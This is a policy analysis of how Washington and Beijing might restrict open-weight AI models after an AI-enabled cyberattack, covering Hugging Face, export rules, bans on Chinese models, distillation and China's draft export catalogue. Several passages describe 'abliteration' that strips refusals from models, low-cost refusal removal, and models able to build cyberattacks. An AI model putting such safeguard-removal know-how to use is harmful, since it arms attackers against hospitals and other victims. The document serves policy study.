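Hugging Face is the most important of these companies for downloads, and it already hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. A common way to remove them is "abliteration", which changes the weights so that the model loses its ability to refuse requests. WYSU (2026) reported in May that the site listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July under the "abliterated" label and two similar ones.

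Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same user still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the user's own tests, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Models that other users openly marketed for attacks were also still up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

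The policy is hard to apply because people have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face itself needed one to investigate the break-in of July 2026. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but thought that giving everybody models with the safeguards already removed was a different matter.

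No federal law clearly lets officials order Hugging Face to delete a model because it is dangerous. Officials could ask the company to delete it, and after a disaster the company would probably agree, but they could not threaten it, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. If Commerce added weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, it could require platforms to stop foreign downloads, and many platforms would probably remove the files to avoid checking every user.

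A takedown would still miss many copies. A platform can automatically recognise an exact copy of a file, but any change to the weights means the file no longer matches. People can also share weights directly or use sites abroad, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Even so, a takedown would make the model harder for unskilled criminals to find.

#### Cloud services and business users

A rule would have to treat two kinds of cloud service differently. Some cloud companies run a particular model themselves and sell access to it. They know which model it is, can read the requests, and could quickly stop offering it. Others rent out machines on which customers install whatever software they like. These companies may not know which model a customer is running, and checking would mean inspecting customers' private data, including that of banks and hospitals. They can more easily identify the customer.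 In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, under a 2021 emergency order that it could use again after an attack.

Commerce has less power over what those customers do. It has said in past opinions that renting computing to a foreigner is not an export. To regulate such rentals, it would need the Remote Access Security Act to become law, or a court to accept the reading it used against Anthropic. Even then, an attacker could rent machines in another country.

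The federal government could do little to stop American businesses from running the model on their own computers. No federal agency has a general power to tell a private company which software it may use. Bank supervisors could press banks to drop a model the supervisors considered unsafe, and agencies could write conditions into federal contracts, but neither measure would bind a shop or law firm that has no federal contracts.

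#### New versions

Officials have the most control over the developer's next model, because its weights are still in one place. They may be able to exercise that control without an order. In June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration has not published the framework for its voluntary reviews, and outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

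Delaying the next official version would not stop people from improving the last one. Anyone with the weights can train them further on examples of hacking, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. A delay would also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing stronger models.

### A worked case

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a large model on March 1. By the end of the month, people have downloaded them 50,000 times and posted 200 modified versions. On April 1, attackers use one of those versions to shut down the computer systems of 100 hospitals in several states, and patients die. The table shows what the federal government could order in this hypothetical case under the powers described above.

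| When | Possible order | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The developer needs a licence before sending the model or its successor abroad | Commerce letter | The published model is outside the export rules |
| Day 1 | Federal agencies stop using the model | The government's control of its own systems | Nobody else has to comply |
| By day 90 | American sites stop offering listed weights to foreigners | New export rule with an exception to section 734.7 | Free-speech lawsuits, and copies abroad |
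| By day 90 | Cloud companies check who their foreign customers are | Emergency order of 2021 | Attackers can use stolen identities or foreign clouds |
| After Congress acts | Nobody may publish or run listed weights, even inside the United States | New law | Free-speech lawsuits, and private copies |
| After Congress acts | Platforms pay damages for harm done with models they host | New law | Small platforms may close, and foreign ones may ignore it |

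On the first day, the most useful steps would rely on ordinary criminal law. The FBI could get warrants for the records of Hugging Face and the cloud companies to look for the attackers among their customers. Officials would also ask the platforms to take down the model and its 200 variants. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could order civilian agencies to install urgent fixes, but it could only advise private hospitals to do the same.

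The Commerce letter would be the first binding measure on a developer, and it could arrive that evening. The company would have a good argument that the rules did not cover the model it had already published. Its argument about the unpublished successor would be weaker, because those weights would still be secret. It might claim that publishing them needs no licence, since publication removes them from the rules, but few executives would risk relying on that argument while hospitals were turning patients away. By the test used here, the letter would count as restricting open release, although it would not affect the 50,000 copies. If Commerce sent the same letter to closed developers that evening, the response would no longer fall mainly on open release.

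By day 90, at the end of June, Commerce could have a new export rule in force. The hardest part would be choosing a threshold. A limit based on training operations, like the January 2025 one, is quick to write but would catch models that are useless for hacking and miss small ones that are good at it. A limit based on test results would be fairer, and the government's testers already run suitable tests, but developers would need to know in advance which tests counted. Opponents would sue within days, and a judge could suspend the rule as quickly as one blocked the gun-file settlement in 2018. The Treasury could also have imposed sanctions by day 90 if investigators had identified the attackers.

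The export rules could not stop an American from giving the weights to another American. Banning that, or banning any use of the model, would require a new law. Most attempts to hold platforms liable for the harm would also require one, because Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress could also settle the argument over remote access. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to act anyway if Washington wants to keep switching frontier models on and off, because a proper system needs standards and a defined process.

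Congress is usually slow, but it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after September 11, so some of the measures in the last two rows could arrive before day 90. Members in a hurry would probably start from an existing text, and the Remote Access Security Act has already passed one chamber. That bill covers foreigners' use of American technology over the internet and would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

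## What would Washington do if the model were Chinese?

By early December 2026, the United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but American businesses could still run any Chinese model. After a disaster traced to a Chinese model, Washington would probably widen the restrictions on government use first, because officials already had a procedure and a recent example. Extending the restrictions to businesses would be harder because many American companies use these models and President Trump has been trying to improve relations with Beijing.

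### Bans, bills and ideas by December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on DeepSeek on government devices | In force in Texas, New York and Virginia since early 2025 | State employees and some contractors |
| Zhipu on the Entity List | In force since January 2025 | American exporters |
| Limits on DeepSeek in national security systems | Law passed December 2025 | Intelligence agencies |
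| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Ordered July 24, 2026 | Federal agencies and their suppliers |
| Sanctions for copying American models | Bill backed by a House committee in spring 2026 | Foreign AI developers |
| New terms for federal purchases of language models | Draft, with comments due August 3, 2026 | Federal suppliers |
| Entity List designations over distillation | None by mid-October 2026 | American exporters |
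| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 | Businesses that use them |
| Ban in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Recommended by two House committees on November 20, 2026 | Operators such as power companies |

The states acted first. Within weeks of DeepSeek becoming famous in January 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted its use on government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia also banned anyone from using it on the state's wireless networks.

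The main federal measure came in July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order, which DHS issued under a 2018 supply-chain law. Under that law, a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies.

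The DeepSeek order was not a response to the Korean bank attacks, because DHS signed it two months before anyone outside the banks knew of the attacks. It looks like one because it became public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, less than two weeks after CrowdStrike had named DeepSeek's model in the Korean case.

DHS's reasons were also mostly about spying. It feared that whatever officials typed into DeepSeek's apps would reach servers in China, where the authorities could demand it. That worry does not apply to weights an agency runs on its own machines, but the order also covers products built on DeepSeek's models. DHS gave one reason that would apply to the weights, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. Private businesses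 and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

Officials were considering a much milder measure for businesses. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

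Most of the bills in Congress would not restrict businesses either. One Senate bill would remove the DeepSeek app from executive agencies, but DHS has since largely done that without the bill. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), introduced in August, would require yearly reports on China's AI abilities. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The draft purchasing terms in the table, which Robles (2026) describes in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, cover how agencies buy language models in general.

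Proposals for the American companies that host Chinese models were also cautious. In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department publish good practices for cloud companies that test these models. It also wanted the department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. Neither proposal would make a host pay for harm done with a model.

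### What did listing Zhipu achieve?

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying its research helped China modernise its armed forces. Since then American companies have needed a licence to send it chips, software or other controlled items.

Commerce considered listing several more Chinese laboratories that year, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The paper says a listing would effectively block American access to their technology, but Zhipu's listing did not, because the list controls what Americans send to a company and not what they download from it. Zhipu's weights stayed on American websites after the listing, and 18 months later Hugging Face, an American company, openly used one of Zhipu's models to investigate a break-in.

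The listing may have slowed Zhipu's research by cutting off its legal supply of the best American chips. Still, less than two years later the company published GLM-5.3, which government testers rated the best open-weight model at hacking so far.

Listing Moonshot or DeepSeek after a disaster would therefore be quick and look tough, but it would not remove any copies of their models. Cautious American companies might still stop using the models to avoid trouble. By the test used here, a listing would not count as restricting open release, because it limits exports to the developer but leaves people free to publish, host and run the weights.

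The 2019 executive order on foreign technology in supply chains could do more, because it covers installing and using technology as well as buying it. Under it, the Commerce Department could try to forbid American platforms to host a Chinese model and American companies to run it. In June 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, but it did not punish people who kept using copies they already had. A similar ban on weights would probably be challenged in court over the exemption for informational materials, though a judge might hesitate to suspend it while hospitals were still recovering.

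### Distillation and the claim of theft

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models. According to Bot Mutiny, the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

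The advisory is not binding, but it gives officials a ready explanation for a disaster. They could say that a Chinese developer had copied an American model's abilities, left out its safeguards and given the result to everyone, including the attackers. The Edge Singapore reported that American laboratories have already warned that distilled models may not stop users from tasks such as making a biological weapon. If officials see the danger as the result of theft, their natural response is to punish the thief. They are less likely to impose new duties on the American developer if they see it as the victim.

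Congress already has a bill drafted for that response. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the draft, which Representative Bill Huizenga wrote in April 2026. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then backed a bill of this kind unanimously, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, and few AI proposals get that much support from both parties.

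The explanation has two weaknesses. The first is that nobody has shown how much of a Chinese model's hacking ability came from distillation. At a House hearing in April, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argued that China lacks the money, talent and chips to win fairly and so has to compete by "illegitimate means". At the same hearing, Chan described Chinese laboratories' own inventions, such as a DeepSeek design, also adopted by Z.ai, that processes long texts with less computing. Both could be right, because a company can copy a rival's answers and still invent a more efficient way to run its own model. Reuters reported in November 2026 that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation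 in talks as a standard technique.

The other weakness concerns safeguards. According to the House committees' report of November 2026, Zhipu's newest model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Somebody then cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. So the model had safeguards, and anyone could also remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model built without copying another model.

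So far the accusation has led to more technical defences than punishments. In October Anthropic reported further copying attempts and stopped users from editing their conversation history, a change that makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation by October 15. Officials had threatened sanctions as early as July. They seem to be holding the penalty in reserve, and a disaster would give them a reason to use it.

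### What the House committees found

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report, after seven months of work. Their chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are both Republicans. The report makes the fullest case so far for restricting Chinese models.

Much of the evidence comes from three American companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what they told the committees:

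- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One of them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer recognised it.
- DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on running each.

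Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, which is one reason officials find this kind of use hard to track. The committees chose the companies as examples and did not accuse them of breaking the law.

The three cases show how widely American businesses use Chinese models, but they don't show that the models harmed anyone. The committees relied on other research for evidence of harm, such as findings that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics and that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself.

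Those two findings point to different dangers. If a model writes insecure code, the company using it is at risk but can protect itself by switching to another model. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, banning Qwen at Airbnb would not protect the victims, who may never have used Chinese AI.

#### Korea as an "early warning"

The chairmen called the Korean bank attacks an "early warning". Citing public reports, they wrote that the attacker had used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Their account matches CrowdStrike's main findings.

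Other details make the case less useful as a warning about Chinese weights. The intruder also used American tools, including a closed model, and probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Poor security at the Korean firms made the attacks easier.

South Korea also restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, to stop data from leaking to China. Neither that rule nor an American ban on use would be likely to stop a hacker from using a restricted model against a bank.

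#### The recommendations

The committees made 12 recommendations under five headings. Those under "Build the American Alternative" promote American open-weight models. The chairmen asked Trump to give developers of these models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Those under "Know What Is Running" would address hidden model origins through a standard on where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in a product. Anysphere would have to name Moonshot in its list.

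"Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" is the longest part, at about five pages. "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", which deals with distillation, and "Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies" are only about one page each. The emphasis is therefore more on tracking the models and preparing for attacks than on punishing the people who make them.

The committees asked for bans on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver, and in high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically. The infrastructure ban would go furthest, because it would apply to private companies such as electricity suppliers and perhaps hospitals. But neither Bot Mutiny nor Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists a general ban among the recommendations,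 so under them Airbnb could keep using Qwen for customer service.

The committee report is not law, so it does not bind American developers yet. If Congress made the bill of materials compulsory, companies that build on Chinese models would have to disclose it, and closed developers might have to file one too. The measures the two outlets list would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to test their models or report incidents. If Congress started from this report after a disaster, it would have a plan for restricting Chinese weights but not for regulating frontier developers in general.

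The chairmen's best argument for acting early is that delay makes a ban harder to impose. Each company that builds a Chinese model into its products becomes another opponent of restrictions, and after an attack officials might be unable to forbid a model without breaking thousands of services. This argument holds even if a ban on use would never stop a hacker.

### Huawei, DJI and TikTok

The chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment and DJI's drones, which became common in the United States before Washington restricted them. In a third case, TikTok, the law also applied to the companies that distributed the app.

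| Product | Early official warning | Limit on government use | Limit on private users or sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei equipment | October 2012 | August 2018 | November 2022, for new equipment |
| DJI drones | August 2017 | December 2019, for the military | December 2025, for new models |
| TikTok | October 2019 | December 2022 | Law of April 2024, in effect from January 2025 |
| DeepSeek models | April 2025 | July 2026, for civilian agencies | None by December 2026 |

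In the three older cases, Washington restricted its own use years before it restricted anyone else's. The first limits on private users or sellers took four and a half to ten years. Washington has so far moved faster against DeepSeek. CyberScoop reported on the House China committee's warning about DeepSeek in April 2025, and DHS issued its order 15 months later.

No disaster triggered any of these rules. Congress put the Huawei ban into a defence bill amid a trade dispute and worries about the next generation of phone networks. A 2024 law gave security officials a year to review DJI's drones, and the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new foreign drone models just before the deadline. The TikTok law followed classified briefings about propaganda and data collection. The long delays show how Washington acts when it has time. It could move much faster after an attack, since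 it has already given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export order.

As with Zhipu, the Entity List did not stop Americans from using DJI's products. The Commerce Department listed the company in December 2020, and Americans kept buying its drones for years. The later rule still lets them fly the drones they own.

TikTok is the most useful precedent for a rule on weights, because the law set large fines for app stores and hosting companies that kept distributing the app. Congress could treat Hugging Face and the cloud companies the same way. But Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture took over the American business in January 2026. Enforcement can depend on what the president wants from Beijing, even when a law passes with big majorities.

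The comparison with Huawei is weaker on cost. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei's and ZTE's equipment from American networks. The chairmen argue that models could be even harder to deal with, since people can rename them, modify them and build them into other products. Tracing a model is indeed hard, but once a company knows which model it is running, replacing it looks fairly easy. DoorDash told the committees that switching models could take up to six months in the most difficult case and that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. If that is typical, the chairmen have overstated how hard it is for American companies to switch, and a ban would cost less than its opponents suggest.

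### What would hold Washington back

Companies like Chinese models because they are cheap, good enough and easy to adapt. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. That figure includes users worldwide, not just Americans. The Jerusalem Post reported that the three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among many models, were all Chinese.

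A company forced to switch could pay more for a closed model or use an American open-weight one, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. When the House committees checked an independent ranking, the best American open model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's newer Ergo is better but still behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American open models catch up, the business argument against a ban will be much weaker. The committees' plan to subsidise American developers could therefore make a ban easier later, whether or not they intend that.

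Some businesses would also argue that they need Chinese models for defence, as Hugging Face did in July. Those who signed that month's industry letter would make the same argument on their behalf. Washington would probably be more willing to exempt security teams from a ban than to abandon the ban.

Diplomacy may matter more than any of this. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026 and spoke warmly about China. The House chairmen published their report hours after he got home. A year earlier, as part of a trade truce, Washington had suspended a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments now bargain over restrictions on Chinese technology, so Trump might hold back a ban in exchange for something else.

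Beijing has also hinted that it would retaliate. After the DeepSeek order became public, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of ignoring what the two presidents had agreed. It also promised "all necessary measures" against actions that did substantive harm. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports the ministry's view that the United States was using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

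The Chinese objection is partly right. The House committees openly want to win back customers for American developers, and American laboratories have complained that nearly free Chinese models reduce the revenue they need to pay for data centres. A rule that removed the cheap models would help those laboratories whether or not it made anyone safer. But a commercial motive does not make the security concern false. British testers, whose government has less to gain from American sales, also found that the best Chinese models could carry out serious attacks.

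### After an attack on American hospitals

Suppose investigators traced the hospital attack imagined earlier to a modified copy of a Kimi model. On the first day, officials could tell federal agencies to stop using Kimi. They could use CISA's emergency powers for civilian agencies and follow up with an order like the one against DeepSeek. Only government users would have to obey, but this would already count under the test as a restriction on downloadable weights that leaves closed developers alone.

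Commerce would probably put Moonshot on the Entity List within days or weeks. Officials have considered such listings since 2025, and the distillation advisory gives them a justification that does not require proving how the attackers got the model. Sanctions could follow, and would have more effect than a listing because American companies could no longer pay Moonshot for its services. People could still download copies of the model from elsewhere.

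Most American platforms would probably remove Kimi before any rule required it. Within a few months, Commerce could use the supply-chain order to bar platforms from hosting it and keep it out of hospitals, banks and power companies. This seems more likely than a ban on all business use, because it would protect the places voters worry about and let companies like Airbnb keep their chatbots. The House committees have also already recommended something close to it.

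The attackers' identity could change this forecast. If they were ordinary criminals in a third country, Trump could blame them, accept Beijing's help in finding them and keep the restrictions narrow. If they worked for the Chinese state, the diplomatic reason for restraint would disappear, and Congress might well ban American companies from running any Chinese model. Investigators could take months to find out who they were, as the Korean case suggests, and officials would have to choose the first measures without knowing.

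## Would China restrict its own companies' releases?

China's government can block a Chinese model's release before anyone outside the company has the weights, while Washington can only deal with copies after the release. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export rules that would cover the largest open-weight models. Under the draft, officials would approve open releases almost automatically, and Chinese companies have kept publishing weights. But officials could end the automatic approval without a new law, so a pause in Chinese releases after a disaster is more likely than the current policy suggests.

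Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the Chinese government could stop a release "whether through legal or other means". An informal instruction might be enough, since the developer's staff and offices are in China.

If an export rule barred a Chinese company from sending its model weights abroad, the company couldn't safely publish them in China either, because once anyone there could download them, somebody would soon copy them to a foreign website.

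### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, the commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public could comment until November 15.

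The size limits for large models became widely known through a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists three: more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ability in the global top ten. The draft would also restrict models of any size trained on "important data" and ban the export of those trained on "core data", which are the Chinese state's labels for data it considers sensitive.

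How the draft would treat a model depends heavily on how the company offers it abroad. The table combines Stan's account with the commerce ministry's answers to reporters (商务部, 2026).

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell foreigners online access to a restricted model | Outside the rules |
| Offer a lightweight version that runs on a user's own device | Outside the rules |
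| Publish the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Install a restricted model on its own cloud service abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence |
| Export AI technology for finding security flaws | Licence, or an automatic one for open release |
| Export AI technology for generating and altering malware | Banned |
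| Share technology that is already public | Outside the rules |

The ministry says that with an automatic licence, a company could export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. The Biden administration's short-lived rule used the same limit on training operations but exempted open-weight models, whereas the Chinese draft includes them but grants their licences automatically. The practical difference is small for now, but once licences are required, the government can start refusing them.

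The ban on malware technology is the entry closest to the disaster considered here, but it is unclear how much it covers. If it covered every model able to write malware, it would include most good programming models, which would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's promise that the great majority of AI technology would remain free to export. Officials probably have purpose-built attack tools in mind. They could still read the entry more broadly after an attack, and a company that had published a strong hacking model would then be in serious trouble.

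### Would Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 have needed a licence?

Neither needs one now, because both were public before October 16. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) presented the draft alongside GLM-5.3, but the draft exempts public technology, so the new rules would not cover the existing copies.

If the draft had been in force when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, the model would probably have needed a licence, because it was close enough to the best American models to rank in the global top ten. Whether GLM-5.3 would have needed one is less clear and would depend on which ranking officials used. It leads open-weight models at hacking, but that does not put it in the top ten of all models for general ability. Either way, Moonshot and Z.ai could have applied for automatic licences and published as planned.

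Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case, since its roughly 3 trillion parameters are well over the parameter limit, but it may still fall under the limit on training operations. A common estimate of those operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, had a trillion parameters but used only about 32 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Chinese laboratories are short of chips and design their models to save computing, so their models will probably exceed the other two limits more often than this one.

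Under the limit based on rank, a company refused a licence might only have to wait until enough rivals had overtaken its model. AI improves so fast that a model in eighth place at launch could be in twelfth a few months later. Even that delay would give defenders some time.

### The duty already in force

The catalogue was only a draft, but from the day of the announcement until the final catalogue applies, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology. The duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts its owner under foreign control. A start-up therefore can't avoid registration by selling itself to an American company. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

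Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and could publish weights and license their models overseas. MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026). The registration covered some models that were already released and some that were not. Both companies evidently thought that open release counted as an export, even though the announcement does not list it separately.

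Registration does not appear to be a safety check, because none of the main items on the form is a test of what the model can do. Those items are the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, and some of them make little sense for a free file that anyone in the world can download. Officials do still learn which models are about to be released, and would know whom to call if they wanted to delay one.

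Some in the industry welcomed the arrangement. The founder of an AI start-up told the financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) that small companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits were. An analyst at a large brokerage thought foreign customers would trust Chinese models more now that there was a clear procedure.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, almost three weeks after the duty began. In June, the US government had briefly barred all foreigners from using Claude Mythos 5, a closed model with similar hacking ability. So China let anyone download a model of roughly that ability when its officials had a new procedure and an obvious opportunity to object.

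Under the test used here, the registration duty mainly restricts open release, because a company that sells only online access has nothing to register. But the restriction is very light, and it did not follow a disaster.

### What does Beijing want from the controls?

The ministry's stated reason is security. It says AI for generating malware could help attackers get into infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that the danger would be greater if non-state groups obtained it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could speed up cyberattacks.

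The draft also covers a method for making solar cells, which is no use in a cyberattack, so concern about misuse can't explain all of it. A wish to keep valuable technology in China explains the mixture better. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said the updates were needed to prevent an "outflow of core technologies". The catalogue has served this purpose before. In July 2025 the ministries added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) describes as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

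The talks before the draft also point that way. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the commerce ministry asked companies in July how to keep Chinese technology and promising start-ups from ending up in Western hands. One idea was to limit foreigners' downloads of weights while still selling them access to the models. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials also discussed making it a national security offence to steal or leak a company's model technology.

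The third motive is rivalry with the United States. The ministry says the draft is routine and aimed at no country, but it also notes that other major economies control such exports. The talks began in June, the same month as Washington's order against Anthropic. Beijing has used the catalogue in a dispute with Washington before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added content-recommendation technology to it, which gave Beijing a say in the sale.

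None of these motives fits well with automatic licences for open release. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would examine the weights before publication, and if they mainly wanted to keep the technology, they would not let companies give it away. The most likely explanation is that companies partly persuaded the officials. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about tighter controls, and the ministry says it took major companies' advice. Between July and October, the idea of limiting foreign downloads became a requirement to fill in a form.

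#### Did the Korean attacks influence the draft?

The draft was probably not a response to the breaches of South Korean banks, though it came out nine days after CrowdStrike named the models used in them. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials had been discussing limits on both open and closed models since June, months before the breaches became public. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

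The ministry also says it had research institutes and trade bodies assess the list in depth before publication, which would be hard to do in nine days. Its explanation of the draft does not mention Korea. Officials could have added or reworded the malware entry at the last moment, but nothing in the documents suggests they did.

### Openness and control

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some people took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing their weights, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi next spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by calling for better measures against losing control of the technology. The phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's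 language models existed.

Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The October draft fits that view well, since it puts the best open-weight models on a control list but makes it easy to publish them anyway. Catherine Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), similarly argues that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue while making clear that it can cut it off.

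China gains a lot from open release. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen and shared on Hugging Face. Each gives developers another reason to keep using Chinese technology. Webster adds that free weights win goodwill abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices. Free weights also help with the chip shortage, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware.

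Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would persuade Beijing to restrict releases, since anyone in China who used a model to reach a large audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He finds it "entirely possible" that cyber threats to China's own interests would change Beijing's mind. In August he concluded that they had not yet done so, because officials had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

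Whether China would restrict its own companies' releases depends partly on where the disaster happens, because Beijing worries most about harm to China. An attack on American hospitals using a Chinese model would embarrass the Chinese government, but the government would have a much stronger reason to stop the next release if the same model were used against hospitals in China.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

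Instead of withholding weights, developers can leave dangerous material out of training. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but it erased only about a sixth of the improvement over the older model. A criminal would still strongly prefer the new model.

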